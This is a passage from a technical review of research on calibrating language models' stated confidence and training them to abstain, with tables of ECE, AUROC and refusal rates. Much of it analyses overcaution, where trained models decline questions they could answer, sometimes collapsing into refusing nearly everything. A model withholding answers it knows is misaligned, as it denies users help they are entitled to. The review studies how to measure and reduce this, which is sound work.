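| RLCR, HotpotQA | Qwen3-8B | 0.36 → 0.23 | 0.29 → 0.17 | 0.53 → 0.58 | 0.62 → 0.71 |
| RLCR, mathematics | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.26 → 0.10 | 0.49 → 0.25 | 0.47 → 0.67 | 0.52 → 0.60 |
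| Agreement targets | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.59 → 0.06 | 0.22 → 0.19 | 0.60 → 0.77 | 0.65 → 0.70 |
| Agreement targets | Llama-3.1-70B | 0.49 → 0.06 | 0.23 → 0.12 | 0.62 → 0.77 | 0.60 → 0.67 |
| ConfTuner | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.48 → 0.04 | 0.23 → 0.13 | 0.69 → 0.74 | 0.57 → 0.66 |
| ConfTuner | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.63 → 0.42 | 0.31 → 0.25 | 0.69 → 0.72 | 0.60 → 0.68 |
| ConfTuner | Ministral-8B | 0.68 → 0.10 | 0.38 → 0.21 | 0.52 → 0.79 | 0.52 → 0.65 |

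After training, seven of the nine models had an ECE of 0.10 or less on familiar questions, but all nine had an ECE between 0.12 and 0.25 on new ones. In eight of the nine cases, training removed a smaller share of the calibration error on new questions than on familiar ones. Part of this difference comes from the choice of test sets. In the work on agreement targets, the new questions were easier than the familiar ones, so an overconfident model started with less calibration error on them and had less room to improve.

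Discrimination held up better on new questions. AUROC on these questions rose at least slightly in all nine cases, and in four it rose by more than on familiar questions. The final values on new questions were still modest, at 0.60 to 0.71.

Where the direction of the remaining error can be determined, it mostly fits the hard-easy effect, in which average confidence varies less between datasets than accuracy does. The RLCR model was overconfident on SimpleQA and underconfident on CommonsenseQA, GPT-4.1-mini's confidence on trivia carried over to mathematics, and training on hard questions apparently made both of Steyvers and colleagues' models underconfident on TruthfulQA. The good transfer from MMLU-Pro to TriviaQA is the clearest exception.

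Relabelling can correct this kind of error, but it requires a graded sample of the model's answers in the new field. An average over several new datasets can't replace that sample because it doesn't show whether the model will be too confident or too cautious in that field.

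## When does training make a model overcautious?

The methods described so far train a model to state its confidence in every answer. A cruder approach trains it to say "I don't know" when it is likely to be wrong. Refusal is all or nothing, so a model that refuses too readily withholds correct answers instead of only understating its confidence in them. Most of the clear cases of overcaution come from this kind of training.

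### Teaching a model to say "I don't know"

The supervised version is called refusal-aware instruction tuning. Its basic form, R-Tuning, has three steps:

1. The model answers every question in a training set.
2. The researchers keep the questions it got right as they are, and replace the answer to every other question with "I don't know".
3. They fine-tune the model on the result.

The trained model makes fewer errors but also declines questions it could have answered. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024) report in *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* that accuracy fell by more than a third on two benchmarks, from 45% to 29% on TriviaQA and from 25% to 16% on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. They attribute the excess refusals to two conflicts in the training data.

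In a static conflict, nearly identical questions have opposite labels. A model may know the capital of one small country but not of its neighbour, so one question is labelled with its answer and the other with "I don't know". Zhu and colleagues compared the activations that questions produce in the model's last layer. A substantial share of the "I don't know" questions had a cosine similarity above 0.97 with at least one question labelled with its answer.

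If the model can't tell such questions apart, it can only reproduce how often each label occurs. When 60% of a cluster of similar questions are labeled "I don't know", a model that always gives its most probable response refuses all of them. The training sets in these experiments made this more likely because they contained four refusals for every answer.

In a dynamic conflict, the model's knowledge changes during training while the labels stay the same. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on questions it already answered correctly and consistently. On MMLU, this raised the probability of the right option for 69% of the questions where that probability had been below one half. Training the model to say "I don't know" to those questions would teach it to decline some that it was becoming able to answer. However, the 69% includes very small increases, and the share on TriviaQA was only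 about 12%.

CRaFT removes refusal examples for questions on which the model's answers improved in this trial run. From the rest, it keeps the known questions with the most consistent answers and the unknown ones with the least consistent answers, which separates the two groups more clearly.

### What the corrections recovered

*GRAIT* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) selects training examples by their gradients, the changes each example would make to the model's weights. It keeps the refusal examples that do most to teach the model to refuse unknown questions, then gives more weight to those that do little to teach it to refuse known ones. The table shows the results for Llama-3-8B as percentages of all questions.

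| Method | MMLU, right | MMLU, wrong | MMLU, declined | TriviaQA, right | TriviaQA, wrong | TriviaQA, declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 66.8 | 33.1 | 0.1 | 66.8 | 33.2 | 0 |
| R-Tuning | 63.9 | 21.6 | 14.5 | 56.6 | 28.3 | 15.1 |
| CRaFT | 53.3 | 9.6 | 37.1 | 57.8 | 27.7 | 14.5 |
| GRAIT | 50.4 | 6.9 | 42.7 | 55.3 | 18.3 | 26.4 |

The corrections recovered very few correct answers. On TriviaQA, CRaFT regained 1.2 of the 10.2 points that R-Tuning had lost, and GRAIT lost another 1.3. Their main benefit was fewer wrong answers. GRAIT's share of wrong answers on TriviaQA was 10 points lower than R-Tuning's, a good trade for losing 1.3 points of correct answers. On MMLU, GRAIT's refusal rate was 28 points higher than R-Tuning's, and its share of correct answers was lower by almost half that amount.

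The choice of "known" examples also affects how cautious the model becomes. GRAIT uses the questions that the model answers most reliably. When the researchers picked known questions at random instead, the model declined 18% of MMLU questions rather than 43%, but it got 20.5% of all questions wrong rather than 6.9%. A model that sees answers only to the questions it is surest about may learn to decline any question it is less sure about.

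*GRAIT* concludes that training of this kind can reduce over-refusal but not eliminate it. A refusal example's effect on unknown questions correlated at 0.89 with its effect on known ones, so the examples that best teach a model to decline what it doesn't know also tend to make it decline questions it could answer.

### Prudence and over-conservativeness

A fall in accuracy does not always come from refusals. After R-Tuning on TriviaQA, Llama-3-8B's accuracy on Natural Questions fell from 40% to 25%, although it declined almost nothing. To isolate excess refusals, Yang, Chern and colleagues, in *Alignment for Honesty* (2023), compare the model's responses to each question before and after training. They define two scores:

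$$\text{over-conservativeness} = \frac{\text{right before, declined after}}{\text{all right before}}$$

$$\text{prudence} = \frac{\text{wrong or declined before, declined after}}{\text{wrong or declined before, and not right after}}$$

Suppose a model got 60 of 100 questions right before training. If it now declines 9 of those 60, its over-conservativeness is 15%. Suppose it also declines 24 of the 40 questions it got wrong, gets 12 wrong again and gets 4 right. Its prudence is 24 / 36 = 67%, since prudence excludes the 4 it now gets right. The honesty score averages prudence and one minus over-conservativeness, which gives 76% here. A model that declines every question and one that declines none both score 50%.

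The researchers trained Llama-2-13B on 8,000 TriviaQA questions, sampling ten answers to each to decide whether the model knew it. Their "absolute" method treats a question as known if at least one of the ten answers is right. Two variants add the model's confidence to its answers to known questions, one as a number and the other in words. The "multisample" method trains on all ten responses, with a refusal in place of each wrong one. The scores are percentages.

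| Method | Prudence, TriviaQA | Over-conservativeness, TriviaQA | Prudence, new questions | Over-conservativeness, new questions | Over-conservativeness, surely known questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only, no training | 34 | 12 | 20 | 5 | 2 |
| Absolute | 48 | 10 | 31 | 10 | 8 |
| Confidence in numbers | 61 | 12 | 47 | 12 | 5 |
| Confidence in words | 59 | 11 | 51 | 14 | 4 |
| Multisample | 68 | 16 | 65 | 24 | 9 |

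The "new questions" come from Natural Questions. The last column uses 1,000 questions that the untrained model answered without a mistake.

The multisample method makes models cautious because of how it labels questions. A question the model answers correctly three times out of ten appears in the training data with three answers and seven refusals, so a model that gives its most probable response will decline to answer it. The absolute method would label the same question as known. The multisample method effectively raises the threshold for answering from roughly a 10% chance of being right to 50%.

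An over-conservativeness of 24% overstates the harm, because some of the answers the model no longer gives were lucky guesses. The last column is better evidence of real overcaution. It shows that training made the model decline to answer 4% to 9% of the questions it clearly knew.

### Refusals for safety reasons

Models also decline requests because an answer would be harmful, breach someone's privacy or break the law. Such a refusal doesn't show whether the model knows the answer, so it should not count as expressed uncertainty. It can have almost the same wording as a refusal due to uncertainty, and part of the mechanism can be almost the same too.

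For *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) wrote 213 sets of four matched prompts. Each set contained one prompt that a model should decline for lack of knowledge, one that it should decline for safety, and an answerable version of each. In six models, the change in internal activity between answering and declining was similar for the two kinds of refusal, with a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79. A classifier trained on safety refusals identified knowledge refusals with 80–86% accuracy, but one trained on knowledge refusals was only 58–63% accurate on safety refusals.

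Training models on safety refusals before knowledge refusals also reduced their general ability and made them give fewer correct answers. The reverse order largely avoided both losses.

In *Refusal Tokens*, Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) train a model to begin each refusal with a special token that identifies the category of refusal. The model then declines only if the probability of that token exceeds a threshold, which a developer can change for each category without retraining. They also found that the trade-off between correct and mistaken refusals improved when the training data included answerable questions that closely resembled ones the model should decline.

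### Rewarding abstention

Reinforcement learning can teach abstention without anyone labelling questions as known or unknown. In the simplest reward, a right answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs *k* points. If an answer has probability *p* of being right, the expected reward for giving it is *p* − *k*(1 − *p*). This is above zero only when

$$p > \frac{k}{1+k}$$

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Declining is better below | Expected reward for answering at 60% |
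|---|---|---|
| 0 | never | +0.60 |
| 0.25 | 20% | +0.50 |
| 1 | 50% | +0.20 |
| 4.5 | 82% | −1.20 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.00 |

If declining earns *r* points instead of 0, the threshold becomes (*k* + *r*)/(1 + *k*). With a penalty of 1 and a reward of 0.5 for declining, it rises from 50% to 75%. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that changing this reward gives direct control over the trade-off between accuracy and errors. Moderate rewards reduced errors without a severe loss of accuracy, especially in larger models.

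A model that declined only below the threshold would not be overcautious by the standard of its reward, but it could still be overcautious for its users. A penalty of 4.5 may suit medical advice, but a model trained with it would withhold many trivia answers that people would accept with an 80% chance of being right.

### Collapse into constant abstention

In practice, training often overshoots the threshold. *TruthRL* (2025) uses a penalty of 1 for wrong answers and trains with GRPO. Refusals become more common when a group of responses to the same question contains only refusals and wrong answers, because the refusals have the higher reward, and less common when the group includes at least one right answer.

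Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *KARL* that groups of responses containing only wrong answers and refusals dominated the early training signal about abstention in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. In such a group, standard GRPO gives refusals the same advantage however small the penalty for wrong answers, because it divides rewards by their standard deviation. One refusal among seven wrong answers always has a reward 2.6 standard deviations above the group's average. Once every response in a group is a refusal, the rewards are equal and the model gets no signal to start answering again.

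Gao and colleagues report that models trained this way often end up declining every question. The final models in their main comparison still answered some questions, but Llama declined 54% of Natural Questions and Qwen declined 83%. Qwen's share of correct answers fell from 23% to 12%.

A larger penalty can also cause collapse. Suppose the penalty is 4.5 in the earlier example, where a model gets 90% of easy questions and 30% of hard ones right, with equal numbers of each.

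| Policy | Average reward per question |
|---|---|
| Answer everything | −1.20 |
| Decline everything | 0 |
| Answer only the easy questions | +0.225 |

The best policy is to answer only the easy questions, but most of the possible gain comes from declining more often on all questions, easy or hard. Declining everything gains 1.2 points per question, and learning to tell easy questions from hard ones adds only 0.225.

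Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor*, show mathematically why a model can get stuck there. Reinforcement learning usually includes an anchor, a penalty for moving away from the original model. One might expect it to pull a model that originally answered nearly everything back towards answering. Let *a* be the model's probability of answering a question, *v* the log-odds of *a*, *v*₀ its value before training, *m* the expected reward for answering and *β* the strength of the anchor. If each question had its own separate *v*, training would change it in proportion to

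$$a(1-a)\,\bigl[\,m - \beta\,(v - v_0)\,\bigr]$$

The factor *a*(1 − *a*) multiplies both the reward's effect and the anchor's. It is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and 0.01 when it answers 1% of the time. So as the answer rate falls from half towards zero, the pressure to answer easy questions and the pull back towards the original model both weaken. Meanwhile, the average reward rises towards zero, so the training curve looks like steady improvement.

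The proof requires that answering everything loses points on average and that questions share the parameters that control abstention. With a separate *v* for each question, the model would learn approximately the right threshold. The proof does not cover ordinary language models, in which the same weights produce both answers and refusals, so the evidence for those models comes from experiments. Within ten training steps, a 1.5-billion-parameter model stopped answering questions that it could demonstrably still solve. In a single run, a 7-billion-parameter model collapsed and later recovered, as the theory allows.

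In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) observed a milder failure. They put a threshold *t* in each prompt and set the penalty for a wrong answer to *t*/(1 − *t*), so that the model should answer only if its chance of being right exceeded *t*. The trained Qwen3-4B largely failed to adjust to the threshold. It declined too often even at *t* = 0, where wrong answers carry no penalty and declining has no benefit.

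Several groups have changed the reward to prevent collapse. KARL rewards a refusal if none of the model's sampled answers to the question was right, and penalizes it otherwise. With this reward, Llama answered 43% of Natural Questions correctly and 17% wrongly, compared with 39% and 55% before training. The same model trained only for correctness got 56% right, so abstention still lowered the share of questions it answered correctly by 13 points.

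*To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) trains agents that search for information, and reduces the reward for declining to answer questions the model usually gets right. It also subtracts a penalty, adjusted for each batch, to counter collapse. In *TIAR*, Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) adjust the reward based on the model's other responses to the same question. They report no loss of accuracy, but the method beat a fixed reward on only 17 of 31 datasets.

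Che et al. and Wu et al. recommend a more basic change, in which the model answers every question and states its confidence. The stated confidence is trained with a proper scoring rule, and software applies the threshold afterwards. Wu et al. show that averaging a rescaled version of the threshold reward over all values of *t* gives *y* − (*c* − *y*)², which is the RLCR reward. Training with this reward preserved accuracy on hard mathematics problems and let users choose their own threshold later.

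### From hard questions to easy ones

A model that has learned caution on hard questions may apply it to easier ones. Gao and colleagues used R-Tuning to train Llama-3.1-8B on Natural Questions, where it had initially answered 39% correctly, and then tested it on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. Before training, the model had answered 82% of the ARC-Challenge questions correctly. Afterwards, it answered 10% correctly and declined 88%, compared with 57% declined on Natural Questions. It must therefore have declined at least 85% of the ARC-Challenge questions it had previously answered correctly.

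| Model and method | ARC-Challenge, right | ARC-Challenge, wrong | ARC-Challenge, declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, before training | 81.7% | 18.0% | 0.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, R-Tuning | 10.3% | 1.9% | 87.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reward of +1, 0 or −1 | 71.9% | 10.0% | 18.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, KARL | 80.0% | 10.9% | 9.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, before training | 88.0% | 11.1% | 0.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, R-Tuning | 52.6% | 2.4% | 45.0% |

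Difficulty is probably only one cause. ARC-Challenge is multiple-choice and Natural Questions is not, so the model also met an unfamiliar format. When GRAIT applied R-Tuning to Llama-3-8B with multiple-choice questions from MMLU, the model declined only 4% of ARC-Challenge questions and its accuracy fell by one point. Reinforcement learning on Natural Questions also did much less damage than R-Tuning, even with the simple reward.

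Training can also make a model's stated confidence too low. In an experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, training on mostly hard questions apparently left two models underconfident on TruthfulQA. Overcaution does more damage when it leads to refusals. A model that states 60% confidence instead of 80% still gives its answer, but if it refuses below a set threshold, a small drop in confidence can make it withhold many answers.

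### The cost of caution when discrimination is weak

If a model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones poorly, the model must withhold many correct answers to avoid errors, even if it is perfectly calibrated. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, illustrate this with a simulation of 25,000 answers, 75% of them right. They drew the confidence of right and wrong answers from two overlapping distributions, then adjusted the values until calibration was almost perfect. The AUROC for separating right from wrong answers was 0.71.

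To cut errors from 25% to 5% of all questions, this model has to discard 52% of its correct answers. Of every 100 questions, it then gets 36 right and 5 wrong and declines 59. Declining at random would have discarded 80% of the correct answers, so the confidence signal helps, but the model still loses many correct answers by being cautious.

The 5% is a share of all questions, including those the model declines. About 12% of the 41 answers it still gives are wrong. A user might reasonably want at most 5% of the given answers to be wrong, but with the same two distributions, that would mean discarding about 97% of the correct answers.

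Discarding half of the correct answers can still be justified. In the simulation, it corresponds to declining whenever confidence is below about 82%, which is the best policy if a wrong answer does 4.5 times as much harm as a right answer does good. It is overcautious only if wrong answers are less harmful than that.

A model that discriminates better between its correct and incorrect answers loses fewer correct answers to caution. Yona and colleagues calculate that the loss falls to about 28% of correct answers at an AUROC of 0.85, and to below 5% only at 0.95 or more. Published AUROC values for realistic factual questions are mostly between 0.70 and 0.85.

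Mathematics may be easier in this respect. Wu and colleagues' model, trained with the RLCR reward, reached an AUROC of at least 0.95 on two sets of competition problems, but only 0.70 on SimpleQA's questions about obscure facts.

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that some factual errors are hard to detect because they come from strong but misleading associations. A model might say Barack Obama was born in Chicago, for example, because his name and the city often appear together. To identify these errors, they blocked the flow of information from the person's name and checked whether the model's prediction changed a lot. Inside the model, these errors looked much like correct recall. Training on them produced a refusal rate of 33%, compared with 82% for errors that did not depend on such an association.

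### Hedging instead of abstaining

Yona and colleagues propose that a model should hedge uncertain answers instead of withholding them. Suppose a model has 100 answers, each with a 60% chance of being right. Withholding them all avoids about 40 errors but loses about 60 correct answers. If the model instead adds a phrase such as "I think, but I'm not sure" to each one, the user gets the correct answers and a warning that any answer may be wrong. Yona and colleagues therefore use the word "hallucination" only for errors that a model states confidently.

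The hedge should reflect how consistently the model would give the same answer if asked again. The model could in principle learn this from its own internal activity, without knowing whether the answer is true. It would still confidently state any errors that it repeats every time. Yona and colleagues accept these as honest mistakes that only better knowledge can correct.

One objection they discuss is that work on hedging could divert effort from making models more knowledgeable. They reply that models need both hedging and knowledge, and that developers already have strong incentives to add knowledge. Another objection is that better probes might find a reliable signal of truth inside models and make it easy for them to abstain. They doubt that one such signal covers the whole range of obscure facts, and Cheang and colleagues' results support that doubt.

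The third objection is that users prefer decisive answers and find constant hedging annoying. Yona and colleagues answer that a model can mark only the doubtful date or line of code and state the rest plainly. That would reduce the annoyance, but hedged answers could still be much less useful. In Zhou and colleagues' trivia experiment, most participants chose to look up a hedged answer instead of relying on it.

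Training a model to hedge also has some of the same problems as training it to say "I don't know". A model that hedges every answer gives users no more guidance than one that always expresses the same confidence. Because base models rarely express doubt, developers have to teach hedging with fixed examples. Like "I don't know" labels, these examples become wrong if the model later learns the answers they teach it to hedge.

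## Why does training often move confidence only part of the way?

After uncertainty training, many models are still overconfident on hard questions, though less than before. Researchers have two main explanations, which are that models start with a few high confidence values and rarely try others during training, and that they don't use all their internal information about likely errors when they state a number. Confidence that changes little with difficulty can also be correct, because a calibrated model that can't tell hard questions from easy ones should state similar confidence for both.

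### How far confidence has moved

Let *c*-old be a model's mean stated confidence before training, *c*-new its mean afterwards, and *a* its accuracy. Partial updating means that

$$c_{\text{new}} = c_{\text{old}} + \lambda\,(a - c_{\text{old}})$$

with λ between 0 and 1. Solving for λ gives

$$\lambda = \frac{c_{\text{new}} - c_{\text{old}}}{a - c_{\text{old}}}$$

Here *a* is the accuracy after training, since the new confidence should match it. Suppose training raises accuracy from 60% to 75% and leaves confidence at 90%. The signed gap halves, but λ is 0 because confidence has not moved. λ also becomes erratic when the model was nearly calibrated before training. If the original gap was 2 points, a 6-point fall in confidence gives a λ of 3.

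A λ of 1 doesn't guarantee calibration, because opposite errors can cancel in the averages. A second quantity, the response to difficulty, is the difference in mean confidence between easy and hard questions divided by the difference in accuracy. In the earlier example, the model is right on 90% of easy questions and 30% of hard ones, so its mean confidence should be 60 points higher on the easy ones.

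| Model | Confidence on easy questions | Confidence on hard questions | λ | Response to difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 95% | 85% | 0 | 0.17 |
| Half updated | 92.5% | 57.5% | 0.5 | 0.58 |
| Flat | 70% | 50% | 1 | 0.33 |
| Overcautious | 75% | 15% | 1.5 | 1 |
| Calibrated | 90% | 30% | 1 | 1 |

The half-updated model is too confident on both kinds of question, so lowering its confidence further would help. The flat model has the right average confidence, but it is underconfident on easy questions and overconfident on hard ones. Lowering its confidence everywhere would worsen its error on easy questions.

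Partial updating also changes the response to difficulty. If training closes the same fraction λ of the gap between confidence and accuracy on both kinds of question, a response of *r* becomes (1 − λ)*r* + λ. For the half-updated model, λ is 0.5, so the response rises from 0.17 to 0.5 × 0.17 + 0.5 ≈ 0.58.

### A narrow range of starting values

Reinforcement learning can reward only the confidence values that a model writes. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues call the distribution of stated confidence before reinforcement learning the "confidence prior". They sampled ten responses per question from Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B on a large set of mathematics problems. All three models mostly repeated a few high values, even when their answers were wrong, and fewer than 5% of responses had a confidence below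 50%.

Ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards only correctness, can further narrow the range of a model's confidence. When Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B this way, the variance of its confidence fell from 0.006 to about 0.001, so the standard deviation fell from about 8 percentage points to about 3.

Wang and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B with the RLCR reward, which combines correctness with the squared error of the stated confidence. Training lowered calibration error, but the model still relied on a few confidence values. On mathematics benchmarks, the three most common accounted for 68% of its responses.

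The trained model's accuracy was 39.1 points lower on MinervaMath than on the easier MATH-500 benchmark, but its mean confidence was only 9.7 points lower. Its response to difficulty, the drop in confidence divided by the drop in accuracy, was therefore about 0.25.

| | MATH-500 | MinervaMath |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy after training | 91% | 52% |
| Mean confidence before training | about 98% | about 95% |
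| Mean confidence after training | about 84% | about 75% |
| λ | about 1.9 | about 0.5 |

The confidence levels in the table follow from the published accuracies, gaps and calibration errors, assuming that before training the model was overconfident at every level it used. Training removed about half of the overconfidence on the harder benchmark and overshot on the easier one. A single λ for both would have hidden this difference. On Natural Questions, the model was right only 23% of the time but stated about 76% confidence on average, no lower than on MinervaMath.

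### Why rare values get little training

Suppose a model chooses among a fixed list of confidence values. It gives each value *i* a raw score η, and the probability π of writing that value is

$$\pi_i = \frac{e^{\eta_i}}{\sum_j e^{\eta_j}}$$

If the answer has probability *p* of being right, the expected reward for stating the value *c* is the negative of the expected Brier score:

$$u_i = -(c_i - p)^2 - p(1-p)$$

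The correctness part of the RLCR reward makes no difference here, because the answer is already on the page when the model writes its confidence. The model's average reward is the sum of π × *u* over all values, which Wang and colleagues call *J*. Raising one score by a small amount raises the probability of that value in proportion to π(1 − π) and takes the same amount of probability from the others. The effect on the average reward is therefore

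$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \eta_i} = \pi_i(1-\pi_i)\,u_i - \sum_{j \neq i} \pi_i \pi_j\, u_j = \pi_i\,(u_i - J)$$

The rewards for different values differ by at most 1, and *J* is their average, so the difference in brackets is at most 1. The gradient on each value's score is therefore at most π, the probability that the model currently writes that value. If the model writes a value 2% of the time, the gradient on its score is at most 0.02, however high its reward.

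The score of the dominant value also changes slowly. If the model writes one value with probability 1 − ε, the average reward is within ε of that value's reward, so the gradient on its score is at most ε. The gradients on all scores add up to at most 2ε.

For example, suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being right, and the model states 90% with probability 0.98 and 30% with probability 0.02. The gradient on the score for "30%" is 0.007. If the model stated each number half the time, the gradient would be 0.09, about thirteen times larger. Eight independent samples also have only a 15% chance of including "30%" at least once.

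A second result is that if the model nearly always states a value at least δ away from *p*, its expected Brier score is higher than the best possible score by nearly δ² or more. For example, if an answer has a 30% chance of being right and the model never states a confidence below 70%, the expected score is at least 0.16 higher than the best possible.

The gradient bound implies that learning is slow, but it doesn't set a permanent limit. It assumes each situation has its own scores, but in a real model the same weights affect many questions, so progress on one can help with another. GRPO also changes the size of the steps by dividing by the spread of rewards. Damani and colleagues' RLCR model reached an ECE of 0.03 on familiar questions, so slow learning doesn't always prevent good average calibration.

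Wang and colleagues also report that AUROC fell during training, from 0.71–0.74 to 0.64–0.68 across three methods. On the mathematics benchmarks, however, the RLCR model's average AUROC rose from 0.72 before training to 0.82. The results probably differ because training kept only questions with both right and wrong responses. With very easy and very hard questions removed, a model gets less credit for telling easy questions from hard ones and has to tell right responses from wrong ones.

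### Widening the range before reinforcement learning

Wang and colleagues' remedy, CalibSFT, is a stage of supervised fine-tuning that teaches the model to use the whole scale before reinforcement learning starts:

1. The model answers each training question 50 times.
2. Each response gets a confidence target halfway between its own outcome (1 or 0) and the share of correct responses to the question.
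3. The researchers select the same number of responses for every target value. This matters because 61% of the raw targets were exactly 0 or 1.
4. Training on correct responses covers the reasoning, the answer and the confidence. Training on incorrect responses covers only the confidence, so the model learns to doubt its mistakes without learning to repeat them.

Like CREDO's mixed target, this target shrinks the differences between responses to the same question. It reduces them to about half their true size. The later reinforcement learning can correct this if its reward is a proper scoring rule.

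The researchers tested Qwen3-8B on eight mathematics benchmarks and eight others covering trivia, reading and general reasoning. They trained it with five kinds of reinforcement learning, including CoCA and C3RL, which also train answers and confidence together. The table gives average results without and with CalibSFT.

| Method | ECE, mathematics | ECE, other | AUROC, mathematics | AUROC, other |
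|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR | 0.14 → 0.09 | 0.31 → 0.18 | 0.82 → 0.86 | 0.69 → 0.71 |
| *Rewarding Doubt* | 0.17 → 0.14 | 0.24 → 0.19 | 0.81 → 0.87 | 0.70 → 0.74 |
| CoCA | 0.20 → 0.19 | 0.24 → 0.19 | 0.81 → 0.86 | 0.67 → 0.71 |
| DCPO | 0.12 → 0.10 | 0.32 → 0.17 | 0.78 → 0.85 | 0.68 → 0.73 |
| C3RL | 0.28 → 0.14 | 0.48 → 0.17 | 0.68 → 0.80 | 0.62 → 0.63 |

Every average improved, and accuracy rose slightly, by 1.2 points in mathematics and 1.5 points elsewhere. CalibSFT also raised the share of mathematics questions the RLCR model could answer from 31% to 63%, under a statistical guarantee of at most 10% errors among accepted answers. But the ECE outside mathematics was still large, at 0.17 to 0.19.

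CalibSFT does not replace reinforcement learning. Used alone, it lowered ECE from 0.47 to 0.25 on the benchmarks outside mathematics, but AUROC there fell from 0.66 to 0.61. The model had learned to state lower confidence, but had not learned to better distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones on unfamiliar questions. It also lowered its confidence too far on easy questions. On GSM8K, it was right 95% of the time but had an ECE of 0.31, so its mean confidence must have been between 64% and 75%. Adding RLCR after CalibSFT reduced that ECE to 0.03.

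These results fit the idea that a narrow range of starting values limits what training can do, but they don't separate this effect from others. CalibSFT widens the range and also supplies targets based on 50 attempts per question, which contain far more information about difficulty than a single outcome. Comparing balanced with unbalanced targets would help separate the two effects, but Wang and colleagues did this only before reinforcement learning. At that stage, balancing made the model use many more values but hardly changed its calibration. The unbalanced version had a slightly higher AUROC (0.82 versus 0.80).

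### Information that models don't state

A model could also fall short because its stated confidence is not connected to what its internal activity indicates about the answer. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, call this a readout failure. They studied models from three families, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They measured a model's accuracy on each question over 50 attempts and trained a linear probe to predict that accuracy from the model's internal activity before it answered. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's output had a correlation of 0.80 with accuracy.

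They trained a second probe to predict the confidence the model would state. Each probe corresponds to a direction in the space of the model's internal activity, and the cosine similarity between the two directions was below 0.04. Random directions in such a large space are also nearly perpendicular, so these two were little more aligned than chance would produce. The signals may still be related, because activity along two perpendicular directions can rise and fall together.

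To test whether the confidence direction affects what the model states, Miao and Ungar added it to the model's activity or subtracted it. On mathematics problems, this moved Llama-3.1-8B's average stated confidence anywhere from 18% to 86%. When they used the accuracy probe to choose a different adjustment for each question, ECE on those problems fell from 0.15 to 0.04 for Llama, from 0.35 to 0.03 for Mistral-7B and from 0.36 to 0.11 for Qwen. The method needs a separate pass in which the model rates its confidence without solving the problem. When a model solved the problem and rated its confidence in the same pass, the confidence and accuracy directions opposed each other, with a cosine similarity as low as −0.63.

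Larger models show a similar gap. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) had models with 20 to 70 billion parameters play games with hidden information, such as an opponent's card. In four of five settings, probes estimated the hidden information better than the models' own reports did. The fifth, guessing a secret word, required a cruder kind of probe. The gap also varies by subject. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that probes beat stated confidence in all three domains tested, but only modestly in mathematics.

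Stated confidence may partly reflect something other than the chance of being right. *Not One Belief* (2026) describes an experiment by Kumaran in which models answered, stated their confidence, and later chose whether to commit to the answer or abstain. Their stated confidence predicted that choice better than it predicted correctness. The same paper warns that a probe can learn the task itself instead of revealing what the model's activity already encodes, so a successful probe does not prove that the model "knew" it was wrong.

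### Testing the explanations on trained models

Miao and Ungar studied models that had no training in calibration, so their results help explain why models start out overconfident, but not why training only partly corrects this. If the reason is that models leave internal information unused, then even after training, a probe of their internal states should predict correctness better than their stated confidence does.

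*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) reports this comparison for two trained models. One was an 8-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning to forecast news events. Its stated confidence and a probe ranked forecasts almost equally well (AUROC 0.758 and 0.756), but the stated confidence had a higher ECE (0.093, against 0.044 for the probe). The stated numbers were too high at the upper end, and when the model stated 93%, it was right 70% of the time. Relabelling alone could correct that error, so we can explain it without assuming that the model had unused information about which forecasts were wrong.

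The other was Qwen3-8B, trained with a reproduction of DCPO and tested on 145 competition problems with four answers each.

| Qwen3-8B | AUROC, probe | AUROC, best other signal | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before calibration training | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.14 |
| After DCPO | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.06 |

In both cases, token probability was the best signal other than the probe, and stated confidence did no better. Calibration training more than halved the probe's advantage, but the remaining difference was statistically clear (95% interval 0.02 to 0.11). This model had some usable information that its stated confidence did not reflect, even after training designed to bring it out.

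Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, compared the two explanations more directly. They sampled responses to trivia questions, replaced each stated confidence with a probe's estimate, and fine-tuned a base model on the edited responses. On three other sets of factual questions, Qwen3-14B's average ECE fell from 0.54 to 0.11. The same training on the unedited responses reduced it only to 0.52.

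They also trained a version on the observed accuracy for each question. These labels estimated accuracy more closely than the probe did, yet the resulting model had an ECE of 0.23 on the new questions. To find out why, the researchers separated the order of the labels from their values:

| Order of the labels | Values of the labels | ECE on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| Observed accuracy | Observed accuracy | 0.23 |
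| Observed accuracy | Probe | 0.23 |
| Probe | Observed accuracy | 0.15 |
| Probe | Probe | 0.11 |

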